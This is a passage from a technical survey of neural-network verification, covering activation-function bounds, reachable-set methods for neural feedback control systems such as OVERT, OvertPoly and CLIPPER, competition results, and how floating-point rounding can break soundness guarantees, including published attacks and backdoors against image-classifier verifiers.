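In networks that mix ReLU with other nonlinear operations, most of the benefit of splitting comes from splitting the ReLUs. On a small vision transformer, an image network that also multiplies and divides its internal values, the number of proofs rose from 1 without splitting to 47 with ReLU splits alone and 49 with all splits. Results were similar on a benchmark that checks a neural network's operating plans for power plants, whose constraints include sine, sigmoid and products. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 properties with all splits, compared with 21 with ReLU splits alone and 16 without splitting.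 An attack found a counterexample to the remaining property.

### Competition results

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the regular winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the seventh competition for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

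The 2025 winner combines the two strategies. It relies mainly on branch and bound, but for smaller networks it also uses a MILP, with neuron ranges that α-CROWN has tightened first. But the ranking is weaker evidence about curved activation functions, because many of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe use ReLU networks, including those for aircraft collision avoidance and text classification.

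## How tight are the reachable sets in systems steered by neural networks?

A neural feedback system is a system whose next state depends on its current state and on a control signal that a neural network computes from that state. The network acts at every time step, so a verifier has to follow the system over many steps instead of bounding a single output. Sidrane and colleagues use an inverted pendulum as their running example. Its state consists of an angle θ from the vertical and an angular velocity ω, and a motor applies a torque u. With the values in their tests, one step of 0.1 seconds is

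next θ = θ + 0.1ω,

next ω = ω + 0.1(2 sin θ + 8u),

where u is the network's output for the state (θ, ω).

A verifier proves a safety property by showing that the over-approximated reachable set avoids the unsafe set at every step. It proves that the system reaches a goal set by finding a step at which the whole over-approximated set lies inside the goal set.

In most of the tests below, the controller is a ReLU network, which the solver encodes exactly, so the envelopes bound only the sines, products and powers in the equations of motion. For example, the pendulum has one sine per step, while its smallest controller has 50 ReLUs. The tests therefore show how well the envelopes work when a few curved functions recur at every step, but give little evidence about networks with a curved activation function at every neuron.

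### Why errors compound

The simplest method puts a box around the states reachable after one step and starts the next step from the whole box, including any states in it that the system can't reach.

Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° about the origin at each step, starting from an upright square centred there. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but a verifier that replaces the set with such a box at every step ends up with one 16 times as wide, even though it computes each rotation exactly. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

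The activation bounds loosen the reachable sets further, because doubling the width of a box can make the bounds four times looser, and the looser bounds then widen the next box.

The computed reachable set is even looser if the verifier treats the state and the control signal as independent, as interval arithmetic does. If the next state is x + u, with u = −0.5x, then x halves at every step. But for x between −1 and 1, adding the separate ranges of x and u gives −1.5 to 1.5, so the computed set grows even though the true set shrinks.

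### How OVERT computes reachable sets

OVERT avoids this last error by putting the equations of motion and the controller into the same mixed-integer linear program:

1. It splits the equations into sums and one-dimensional functions and bounds each curved function, as described earlier. It turns a product into exp(log x + log y), after shifting and rescaling both factors to make them positive.
2. It makes one copy of the constraints for each time step and links the copies, so that the state leaving one copy enters the next.
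3. It minimises and maximises each state variable. For n state variables this takes 2n optimisation problems, which together give a box.

The number of linked copies determines the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A single-step query is fast but loses accuracy to the wrapping effect. A symbolic query covers several steps at once and computes a box only at the end, so an eight-step query in the rotation example would return the original square. However, a ten-step query for the pendulum contains ten copies of the controller's 50 ReLUs, or 500 in total.

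OVERT therefore alternates between the two. On the 25-step pendulum problem, it runs symbolic queries that end at steps 10, 20 and 25, each starting from the result of the previous one. One-step boxes at the other 22 steps supply the ranges for the envelopes.

OVERT can check whether a property holds without computing the final boxes, by solving a feasibility problem. It adds the unsafe condition to the constraints and checks whether any solution exists. If none exists, the system cannot be in the unsafe set at that step. This is usually faster, because the solver does not have to find the extreme values of every state variable. It is also more precise, because a box around the reachable set can touch the unsafe set even when the reachable set does not.

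### OVERT's results

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools, NNV and dReal. NNV computes reachable sets by passing geometric shapes through the network and the equations of motion, and dReal is a general solver for nonlinear formulas. In one test problem, a pendulum had to keep its angle above −0.2167 radians. In the other, called TORA, a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring, and the cart's position had to stay between −2 and 2.

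| Method | Pendulum, 25 steps | TORA, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OVERT, reachable sets | 99 s, proved | 232 s, proved |
| OVERT, feasibility | 77 s, proved | 79 s, proved |
| NNV, reachable sets | 483 s, not proved | no result in 12 hours |
| dReal, feasibility | no result in 12 hours | 12,655 s, proved |

On the pendulum, NNV's sets were up to three to four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. They then collapsed and no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million shapes by step 8. NNV was built for continuous-time systems, and Sidrane and colleagues added the discrete-time support themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how NNV performs on the problems it was designed for.

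For the pendulum with a second controller that had twice as many neurons, computing one-step boxes took less than four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the property. Alternating them with multi-step symbolic queries proved it in just under 12 minutes. In a cruise-control problem with 55 steps, the symbolic queries tightened the sets only modestly, so their value depends on the system.

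For TORA with the largest controller, which had three layers of 100 ReLUs, proving the property by computing reachable sets took more than 18 hours, while proving it with feasibility queries took less than nine minutes.

All these tests used the 2% error target, and only one further test used a curved activation function. Sidrane and colleagues trained a pendulum controller with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons and bounded each neuron the same way as the sine. The reachable sets closely matched the region covered by simulations, so the envelopes can stay tight through repeated use of a small tanh network. However, the researchers deliberately kept the network small and did not expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLU.

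### One enclosure for each equation of motion

OVERT's program contains a variable for every intermediate result, which keeps the sets tight but makes long queries slow. Before calling the solver, OvertPoly, a later tool by Akinwande and colleagues, combines the one-dimensional bounds into a single polyhedral enclosure for each equation of motion. This enclosure is a region with flat faces that contains the function's graph.

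To bound v·cos θ, the rate at which a car with speed v and heading θ moves along one axis, OvertPoly first bounds v and cos θ separately. It then uses the breakpoints of both bounds to lay a grid over the (θ, v) plane, and stores a lower and an upper height at every grid point. It divides the grid cells into triangles and joins the heights at each triangle's corners with flat faces. With more variables, it uses the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles.

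OvertPoly bounds a sum by adding the lower heights together and the upper heights together. A product of two linear functions is curved, so OvertPoly has to loosen the bounds. The basic version finds the range of each factor over a grid cell and multiplies the ranges with interval arithmetic. Each grid point then takes the loosest bounds from the cells that touch it.

A tighter version uses McCormick bounds, four linear inequalities that enclose a product over a rectangle. If v ranges from 1 to 1.5 and cos θ from 0.5 to 0.8, interval arithmetic shows only that their product lies between 0.5 and 1.2. At the centre of the rectangle, where the true product is 0.8125, the McCormick bounds are 0.775 and 0.85. On a five-step car problem, they reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% and increased the running time from 20 to 24 seconds.

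OvertPoly also leaves out equations that cannot affect the variable it is bounding. On the cruise-control problem, this reduced the time from 186 to 12 seconds.

### OvertPoly against OVERTVerify and CORA

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the software that implements OVERT's reachability method, and with CORA. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved and non-convex, through the system. Each cell gives the running time and the final reachable set's volume.

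| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.12 s; 0.0527 | 0.73 s; 0.0524 | 0.71 s; 1.84 |
| Cruise control | 12.3 s; 0.0134 | 110.9 s; 0.0132 | 4.8 s; 684,160 |
| TORA | 562 s; 0.666 | 984 s; 0.643 | not proved; 603 |
| Car | 3,941 s; 0.0000156 | 16,348 s; 0.0000098 | crashed |

OvertPoly was faster than OVERTVerify on every problem except the pendulum, but its sets were always larger. Their volume was less than 4% larger on the first three problems and 59% larger on the car. Volume exaggerates the difference on the car because the car has four state variables, so a set that is 12% wider in every direction has about 59% more volume.

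CORA computed an enormous reachable set for cruise control but still proved the property, because the property depends on only some of the state variables. A set's volume is therefore an imperfect predictor of whether a verifier will succeed.

OvertPoly loses the most precision when the equations contain many products. Akinwande and colleagues compared it with OVERTVerify on an aircraft attitude problem with six state variables, using symbolic queries of up to 20 steps. OVERTVerify took more than three hours on a three-step query, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even at 20 steps. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller.

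A controller's weights can affect running time more than its size does. When Akinwande and colleagues retrained the TORA controller with the same architecture, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to about 2. OVERTVerify then took 2.2 seconds, so OvertPoly was barely faster. This fits the finding in OVERT that most of the solver's work comes from the network rather than the equations of motion.

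The benchmarks come from the ARCH competition, which defines them in continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition obtains discrete versions with forward Euler integration, which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during each step. A proof for the discrete version does not cover the original continuous motion. The time covered can also differ. OvertPoly's TORA problem covers two seconds, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, while the competition asks for 20 seconds.

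### Working from both ends

A verifier can also reduce compounding error by following the system forward for fewer steps. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine OvertPoly's forward analysis with a backward analysis from the unsafe or goal set. For TORA, they go forward 15 steps from the starting states and backward 5 steps from the target.

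To prove safety, the backward analysis over-approximates the set of states that could enter the unsafe set within the remaining steps. The system is safe if all the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last one also avoids this over-approximation. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward analysis instead computes an under-approximation, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. The last forward set must lie entirely inside it.

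When the analysis runs backward from a target, the range of states to bound isn't known in advance. So the method starts with the system's whole operating region, where the envelopes are loose, and computes a box that contains every possible predecessor of the target. It then redraws the envelopes over that smaller box and repeats the calculation. It stops when a round shrinks the box's volume by about 1% or less, or after ten rounds.

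### Splitting states during the search

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, the newest method in this family, which replaces the mixed-integer program with branch and bound. CLIPPER encloses each equation of motion between two planes. It can choose any slopes for the planes, as SLiR does for lines, and then shifts one plane until it lies below all the heights stored on OvertPoly's grid and the other until it lies above them.

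Because the planes are linear, CLIPPER can back-substitute through the controller and the equations of motion, across several time steps, to the starting state. It bounds each activation function with single lines, so it also supports sigmoid and tanh controllers, which OVERTVerify and OvertPoly do not.

If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a neuron or a state variable. It can split the state at any time step, not just at the start. With 96 parts in each case, allowing splits at later steps made the volume of the final set 27% smaller for the car and 40% smaller for attitude control than splitting only the starting states.

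The table covers the eight benchmarks from the 2025 ARCH competition whose properties Akinwande and colleagues treat as true. A dash means the tool does not support the problem.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 12 s | 111 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA | 0.7 s | 562 s | 984 s | 2.0 s |
| Car | 79.1 s | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | – | – | not proved |
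| Robot navigation, standard controller | 865.1 s | – | – | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 105.5 s | – | – | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | not proved | – | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

On four other benchmarks, simulations indicated that the property was false, so the researchers only timed computing the reachable sets. One was the pendulum, with a slightly smaller starting set than in the OvertPoly tests. The pendulum times in the earlier table are therefore best read as times for computing a reachable set, not for proving safety.

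CLIPPER produced a result on ten of the twelve benchmarks and CORA on eight. But CORA had the smallest final set on six benchmarks, compared with two for CLIPPER, and it was faster on the car and both navigation problems. The likely reason is the wrapping effect, because CLIPPER reports each reachable set as an axis-aligned box, while CORA's shapes can turn with the vehicle. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often, which takes time.

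CORA failed on TORA and the car in the OvertPoly tests but proved both properties here, so the earlier failures did not reflect a basic limit of its method. *Closing the Loop* lists a time step of one second for TORA, but the proofs presumably used a shorter one, because with forward Euler steps of one second the cart would leave the safe region by the fifth step whatever the controller did.

The developers of the OVERT family ran all these comparisons themselves. The ARCH competition does not provide an independent check. Its 2026 participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, with no tool from the OVERT family, and Sasaki and colleagues say the competition does not aim to rank tools.

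CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on any of the 12 benchmarks. On the car problem, only seven of the controller's 500 ReLUs had ranges that included zero during the first pass, so almost all of the network was already exactly linear. Most of the remaining error came from the equations of motion. On an emergency-braking system with a larger, camera-based controller, an earlier method had left 3,868 groups of states undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe, nearly all with a stopping-distance argument that did not require analysing the network.

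Akinwande and colleagues also compared OVERT's bounds with single-line bounds. For the car at step 15, they replaced CLIPPER's planes with separate bounds on each one-dimensional function. Lines derived from OVERT's envelopes gave a reachable set with a volume of 1.23 × 10⁻⁶, and CROWN-style lines gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. Both took about 88 seconds. CLIPPER's planes gave 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ in 12 seconds. Bounding each function separately therefore reduced the volume by more than two-thirds, but once the verifier reduced OVERT's envelopes to one line on each side, they had no advantage over CROWN-style lines.

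## What can break the guarantee on a real computer?

The proof that sound bounds on each neuron give a sound bound on the network assumes exact real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The rounding error in a single operation is at most about one part in 10¹⁶ in double precision and one part in 17 million in single precision. But even an error this small can put an upper bound below the curve, which makes the bound false and invalidates any proof that relies on it.

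### A misplaced inflection point

Cutting tanh slightly to the right of 0 makes the tangent at the cut a false lower bound. If the cut is at a small distance δ from 0, the error is largest at z = −δ, where it equals

2[tanh(δ) − δ(1 − tanh²(δ))] ≈ 4δ³/3.

This is 0.0013 for δ = 0.1 but only about 10⁻⁹ for δ = 0.001, so a slightly misplaced cut causes little error. Missing an inflection point altogether causes much more. If a verifier overlooked GELU's inflection point at √2 and treated the function as convex from −√2 to 3, OVERT's lower bound would end with the tangent at 3, which rises up to 0.14 above the curve.

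The certified interval root finder that Sidrane and colleagues suggest prevents this, because it can't miss a zero of the second derivative. The verifier can then determine which way the curve bends everywhere except inside the short intervals that the root finder returns. It can still use a chord there, because the distance between chord and curve is at most Mh²/8 whichever way the curve bends. For example, SiLU's positive inflection point lies between 2.399 and 2.400, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size. Moving the chord over that interval up by 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ gives an upper bound, and moving it down by the same amount gives a lower bound.

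### A tangent point on the unsafe side

On a range that includes both kinds of curvature, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point d, which the verifier finds numerically. For tanh on [−π/2, π/2], d is about 0.6536. A program can turn an approximate d into a line in three ways, and each reacts differently to an error in d:

| How the program draws the upper line | d too small by 0.01 | d too large by 0.01 |
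|---|---|---|
| from the left end, with the curve's slope at d | sound | too low by up to 0.017 |
| as the tangent at d | too low by up to 0.017 | sound |
| through the left end and the curve's point at d | too low by up to 0.00004 | too low by up to 0.00004 |

CROWN uses the first method, where a smaller d is safe because it gives a steeper line. With the second method, a larger d is safe because it raises the tangent at the left end, as *Certified but Private* proves.

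The same paper describes its line in the third way. It also proves that the chord from the left end is steepest at d, so an error in d in either direction gives a flatter line that cuts through the curve. The resulting error is much smaller because the slope is at its maximum there.

A binary search always has one value known to be too small and one known to be too large. It should return the smaller value for the first method and the larger one for the second. The third method needs an extra margin.

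### Rounding in slopes and intercepts

The exact upper line in this example is about 0.6704z + 0.1359. If a program rounds the slope down to 0.67 and the intercept up to 0.136, the line falls about 0.0002 below tanh near z = 0.654. If it rounds the slope up to 0.68, the line is 0.015 too low at the left end. When the range contains both positive and negative inputs, rounding the slope in either direction can break the bound, because a steeper line is lower at negative inputs and a flatter line is lower at positive inputs.

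The solution is to round the slope first and then calculate the intercept it requires. With slope 0.67, the smallest safe intercept is about 0.1362, so rounding it up to 0.137 gives a valid line. SLiR also chooses a slope first and then shifts the line, so only the shift has to be rounded in the safe direction.

Outward rounding extends this idea to a whole calculation. The program stores each result as an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. This accounts for rounding errors in the calculation, provided the program also has valid bounds on the values of library functions such as tanh.

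The Lipschitz search in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* uses a proved margin to cover the function's variation between the points where the program evaluates it. But the proof assumes that the computed values at those points are exact, so rounding error needs a separate margin.

OVERT instead raises the finished upper bound and lowers the finished lower bound by a fixed margin ε. In the tanh example, the upper bound ends at a height of 0.917 when rounded to three decimals, but tanh(π/2) is about 0.91715, so the rounded bound falls below the function there. An ε of 0.001 would correct this.

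Sidrane and colleagues use ε = 0.01 in their sine example. The printed upper bound appears to omit the 0.01 shift at the left end, where its height is −1.00 instead of −0.99, so it has no margin there.

The shift covers any combination of errors that changes the bound's height by less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the lower bound on tanh would remain valid even if the cut were misplaced by 0.19. But the shift widens the strip between the bounds by 0.02 everywhere, which would increase the area between OVERT's bounds on tanh from about 0.21 to 0.27. A much smaller ε is enough for ordinary rounding in double precision. To make the guarantee rigorous, a verifier would also have to prove that the total error stays below ε.

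### Rounding in the solver

When a mixed-integer solver minimises a state variable, it tracks the value of the best solution found so far and a dual bound, which no solution can go below. The solver stops when the two are close enough. If the best solution has value 0.412 and the dual bound is 0.409, the true minimum is somewhere between them, and a reachable set that starts at 0.412 might leave out reachable states. OVERT therefore starts the set at 0.409. For a maximum, it uses the dual bound above the best solution. Sidrane and colleagues report that the difference between the dual bound and the best solution's value is small in practice.

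Dual bounds protect against a solver that stops early, but the solver also calculates the dual bound itself in floating-point arithmetic. For a linear program that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, a verifier can fix this with a short calculation. Any vector y of non-negative numbers satisfies

c·x ≥ b·y + (c − Aᵀy)·x

for every allowed x. The smallest value of the right side over the known ranges of the variables is therefore a valid lower bound, even if y is only roughly the best choice. The verifier can take y from an ordinary solver and evaluate this one formula with every rounding directed downwards.

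Sidrane and colleagues describe the dual-bound safeguard only for computing reachable sets. Their faster feasibility queries have no objective to minimise, so the proof depends on the solver correctly determining that no solution exists.

Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) showed that an attacker can systematically exploit numerical errors. They attacked MIPVerify, which encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Next, they used the verifier to find the allowed image that came closest to changing the network's answer. The margin there was so small that rounding could change the classification. They altered this image's pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

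They tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, which made 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. The fastest convolution method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN was less prone to false proofs, though only by accident. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness with such a narrow margin.

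But Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from CROWN by designing the network themselves. When a layer's ReLUs are always active, verifiers often merge that layer with the next one by multiplying their weights. The merged layer rounds differently from the two separate layers. Jia and Rinard chose the weights so that one neuron's largest possible input was exactly zero, and CROWN classified the neuron as never active. They found network inputs that activated it in all five implementations.

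A small safety margin, such as proving a property for pixel changes of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, does not restore the guarantee. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can design a network whose later layers multiply a tiny error by 10⁷.

### Deployed networks that compute something else

Even with perfect arithmetic, a verifier proves properties of the mathematical network, and the deployed network may behave differently. In floating-point arithmetic, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different software libraries and processors add in different orders, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next.

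Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit floating-point rounding. They started with a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits and added a backdoor that uses a neuron to sum fixed numbers. The computed sum depends on the precision or the order of addition, and it determines whether the network gives normal or wrong answers. The network classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

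The hardest version adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order the result is 512, the exact answer. If 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 as the computer adds it, and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order gets exactly 512, so its bounds exclude 0, even with outward rounding.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on 100 images and ran the networks in different computing environments. For the order-based backdoors, they combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes, which gave eight environments. A verifier counts as fooled if it declared any image robust:

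| What activates the backdoor | Set-ups fooled, out of 10 | Environments that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed |
| Order, easy version | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| Order, medium version | 6 | 1 of 8 |
| Order, hard version | 10 | 0 of 8 |

The hard version did not activate in any of the eight environments, so it shows a possible failure that the researchers did not observe in deployment. The precision backdoor is stronger evidence because it fooled every verifier and worked on ordinary hardware.

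Szász and colleagues also ran an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues, which targets numerical errors inside the verifier. It succeeded against three of the eight set-ups on which it could run, and all three rely on numerical optimisation.

Outward rounding covers the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the result of every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard.

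Another option is to change the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting neuron outputs to multiples of a number s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁. Exact products of outputs and weights, and sums of those products, are then multiples of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer.

These reported failures came from the solver, from merging layers, and from differences between the verified and the deployed arithmetic, not from the bounds on the activation functions. Both studies used ReLU networks, and linear constraints can describe ReLU exactly. Neither study attacked a network with curved activation functions, so the results don't show that bounds on curves are safe in practice. The closest examples of failures from such bounds are misprints, such as the arctan in SLiR's published formula for tanh, which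 would produce false bounds if a programmer copied it.

### Checking each line at four points

A separate check can catch a false bound whatever caused it. *Certified but Private* gives a simple check for lines that bound S-shaped functions. The paper uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. With them, a company could prove that its network is robust while keeping the weights secret. The paper's system, PANDA, runs CROWN first and then proves that the results are valid, so the proof does not have to include the search for d.

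To check an upper line mz + b, we must show that the gap g(z) = mz + b − σ(z) is never negative between l and u. As in SLiR's formula for the shift, we only need to check l, u and the points where the curve has slope m. The slope of an S-shaped function rises until z = 0 and then falls, so it equals m at no more than two points, z₁ on the left and z₂ on the right. The check therefore needs at most four points, however wide the range is.

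In the tanh example, when d is too large by 0.01, the first method gives a line with slope 0.663. At z₂ ≈ 0.664 this line is 0.017 below tanh, so it fails the check. The line with d too small passes at all four points.

Secrecy adds a complication. If z₁ or z₂ lies outside the range, the gap there doesn't matter, but revealing that it lies outside would give away information about l and u, and so about the weights. PANDA therefore uses the same conditions in every case. The gap must not be negative at l, u and z₁, and z₂ must satisfy

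(u − z₂)·g(z₂) ≥ 0.

If z₂ is less than u, this requires g(z₂) to be at least zero. If z₂ is greater than u, it requires g(z₂) to be at most zero, which is not necessary for soundness. The paper proves that CROWN's lines always meet these conditions in exact arithmetic.

The check may also reject other valid lines, including lines with a margin for rounding. On [−π/2, 0.65], CROWN uses the chord, and z₂ is just to the right of 0.65. Raising the chord by 0.00001 makes g(z₂) positive, so the check rejects the line even though it is still an upper bound.

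PANDA's proofs use whole numbers, so the system rounds every value (to 14 bits in most tests) and looks up the activation function in a table. If the nearest table entry is a distance δ from z₂, the check can miss an error of about ½|σ″|δ². For tanh with δ = 0.001, this error is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove the rounded checks are sound.

In its tests, PANDA confirmed every property that CROWN had proved. Rounding changed the output bounds by an average of 6.3% on the largest tanh network, which has four layers of up to 1,024 neurons. These results suggest that rounding rarely prevents a proof, but they don't show that every rounded bound is valid. For this network, producing a proof took 334 seconds and checking it took 14, while running CROWN took 0.46. The tested software omitted the parts of the protocol that hide the weights. The researchers expect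 these parts to add only a small constant factor to the proving time. Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, uses interval analysis to prove that rounding preserves soundness, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce.

### Testing and proving the verifier

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that claims to prove a property with a known counterexample must contain an error, although the wrong answer does not identify the cause. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version that the α,β-CROWN team proposed for the 2025 verification competition. The competition included this version, which had ReLU networks and only false properties.

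Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of errors that tests might miss, but only for the arithmetic that the theorem describes. For example, if TorchLean's definition of a network uses real numbers, its check of a verifier's bounds can detect a wrong formula or a false bound, but it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses robustness when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.
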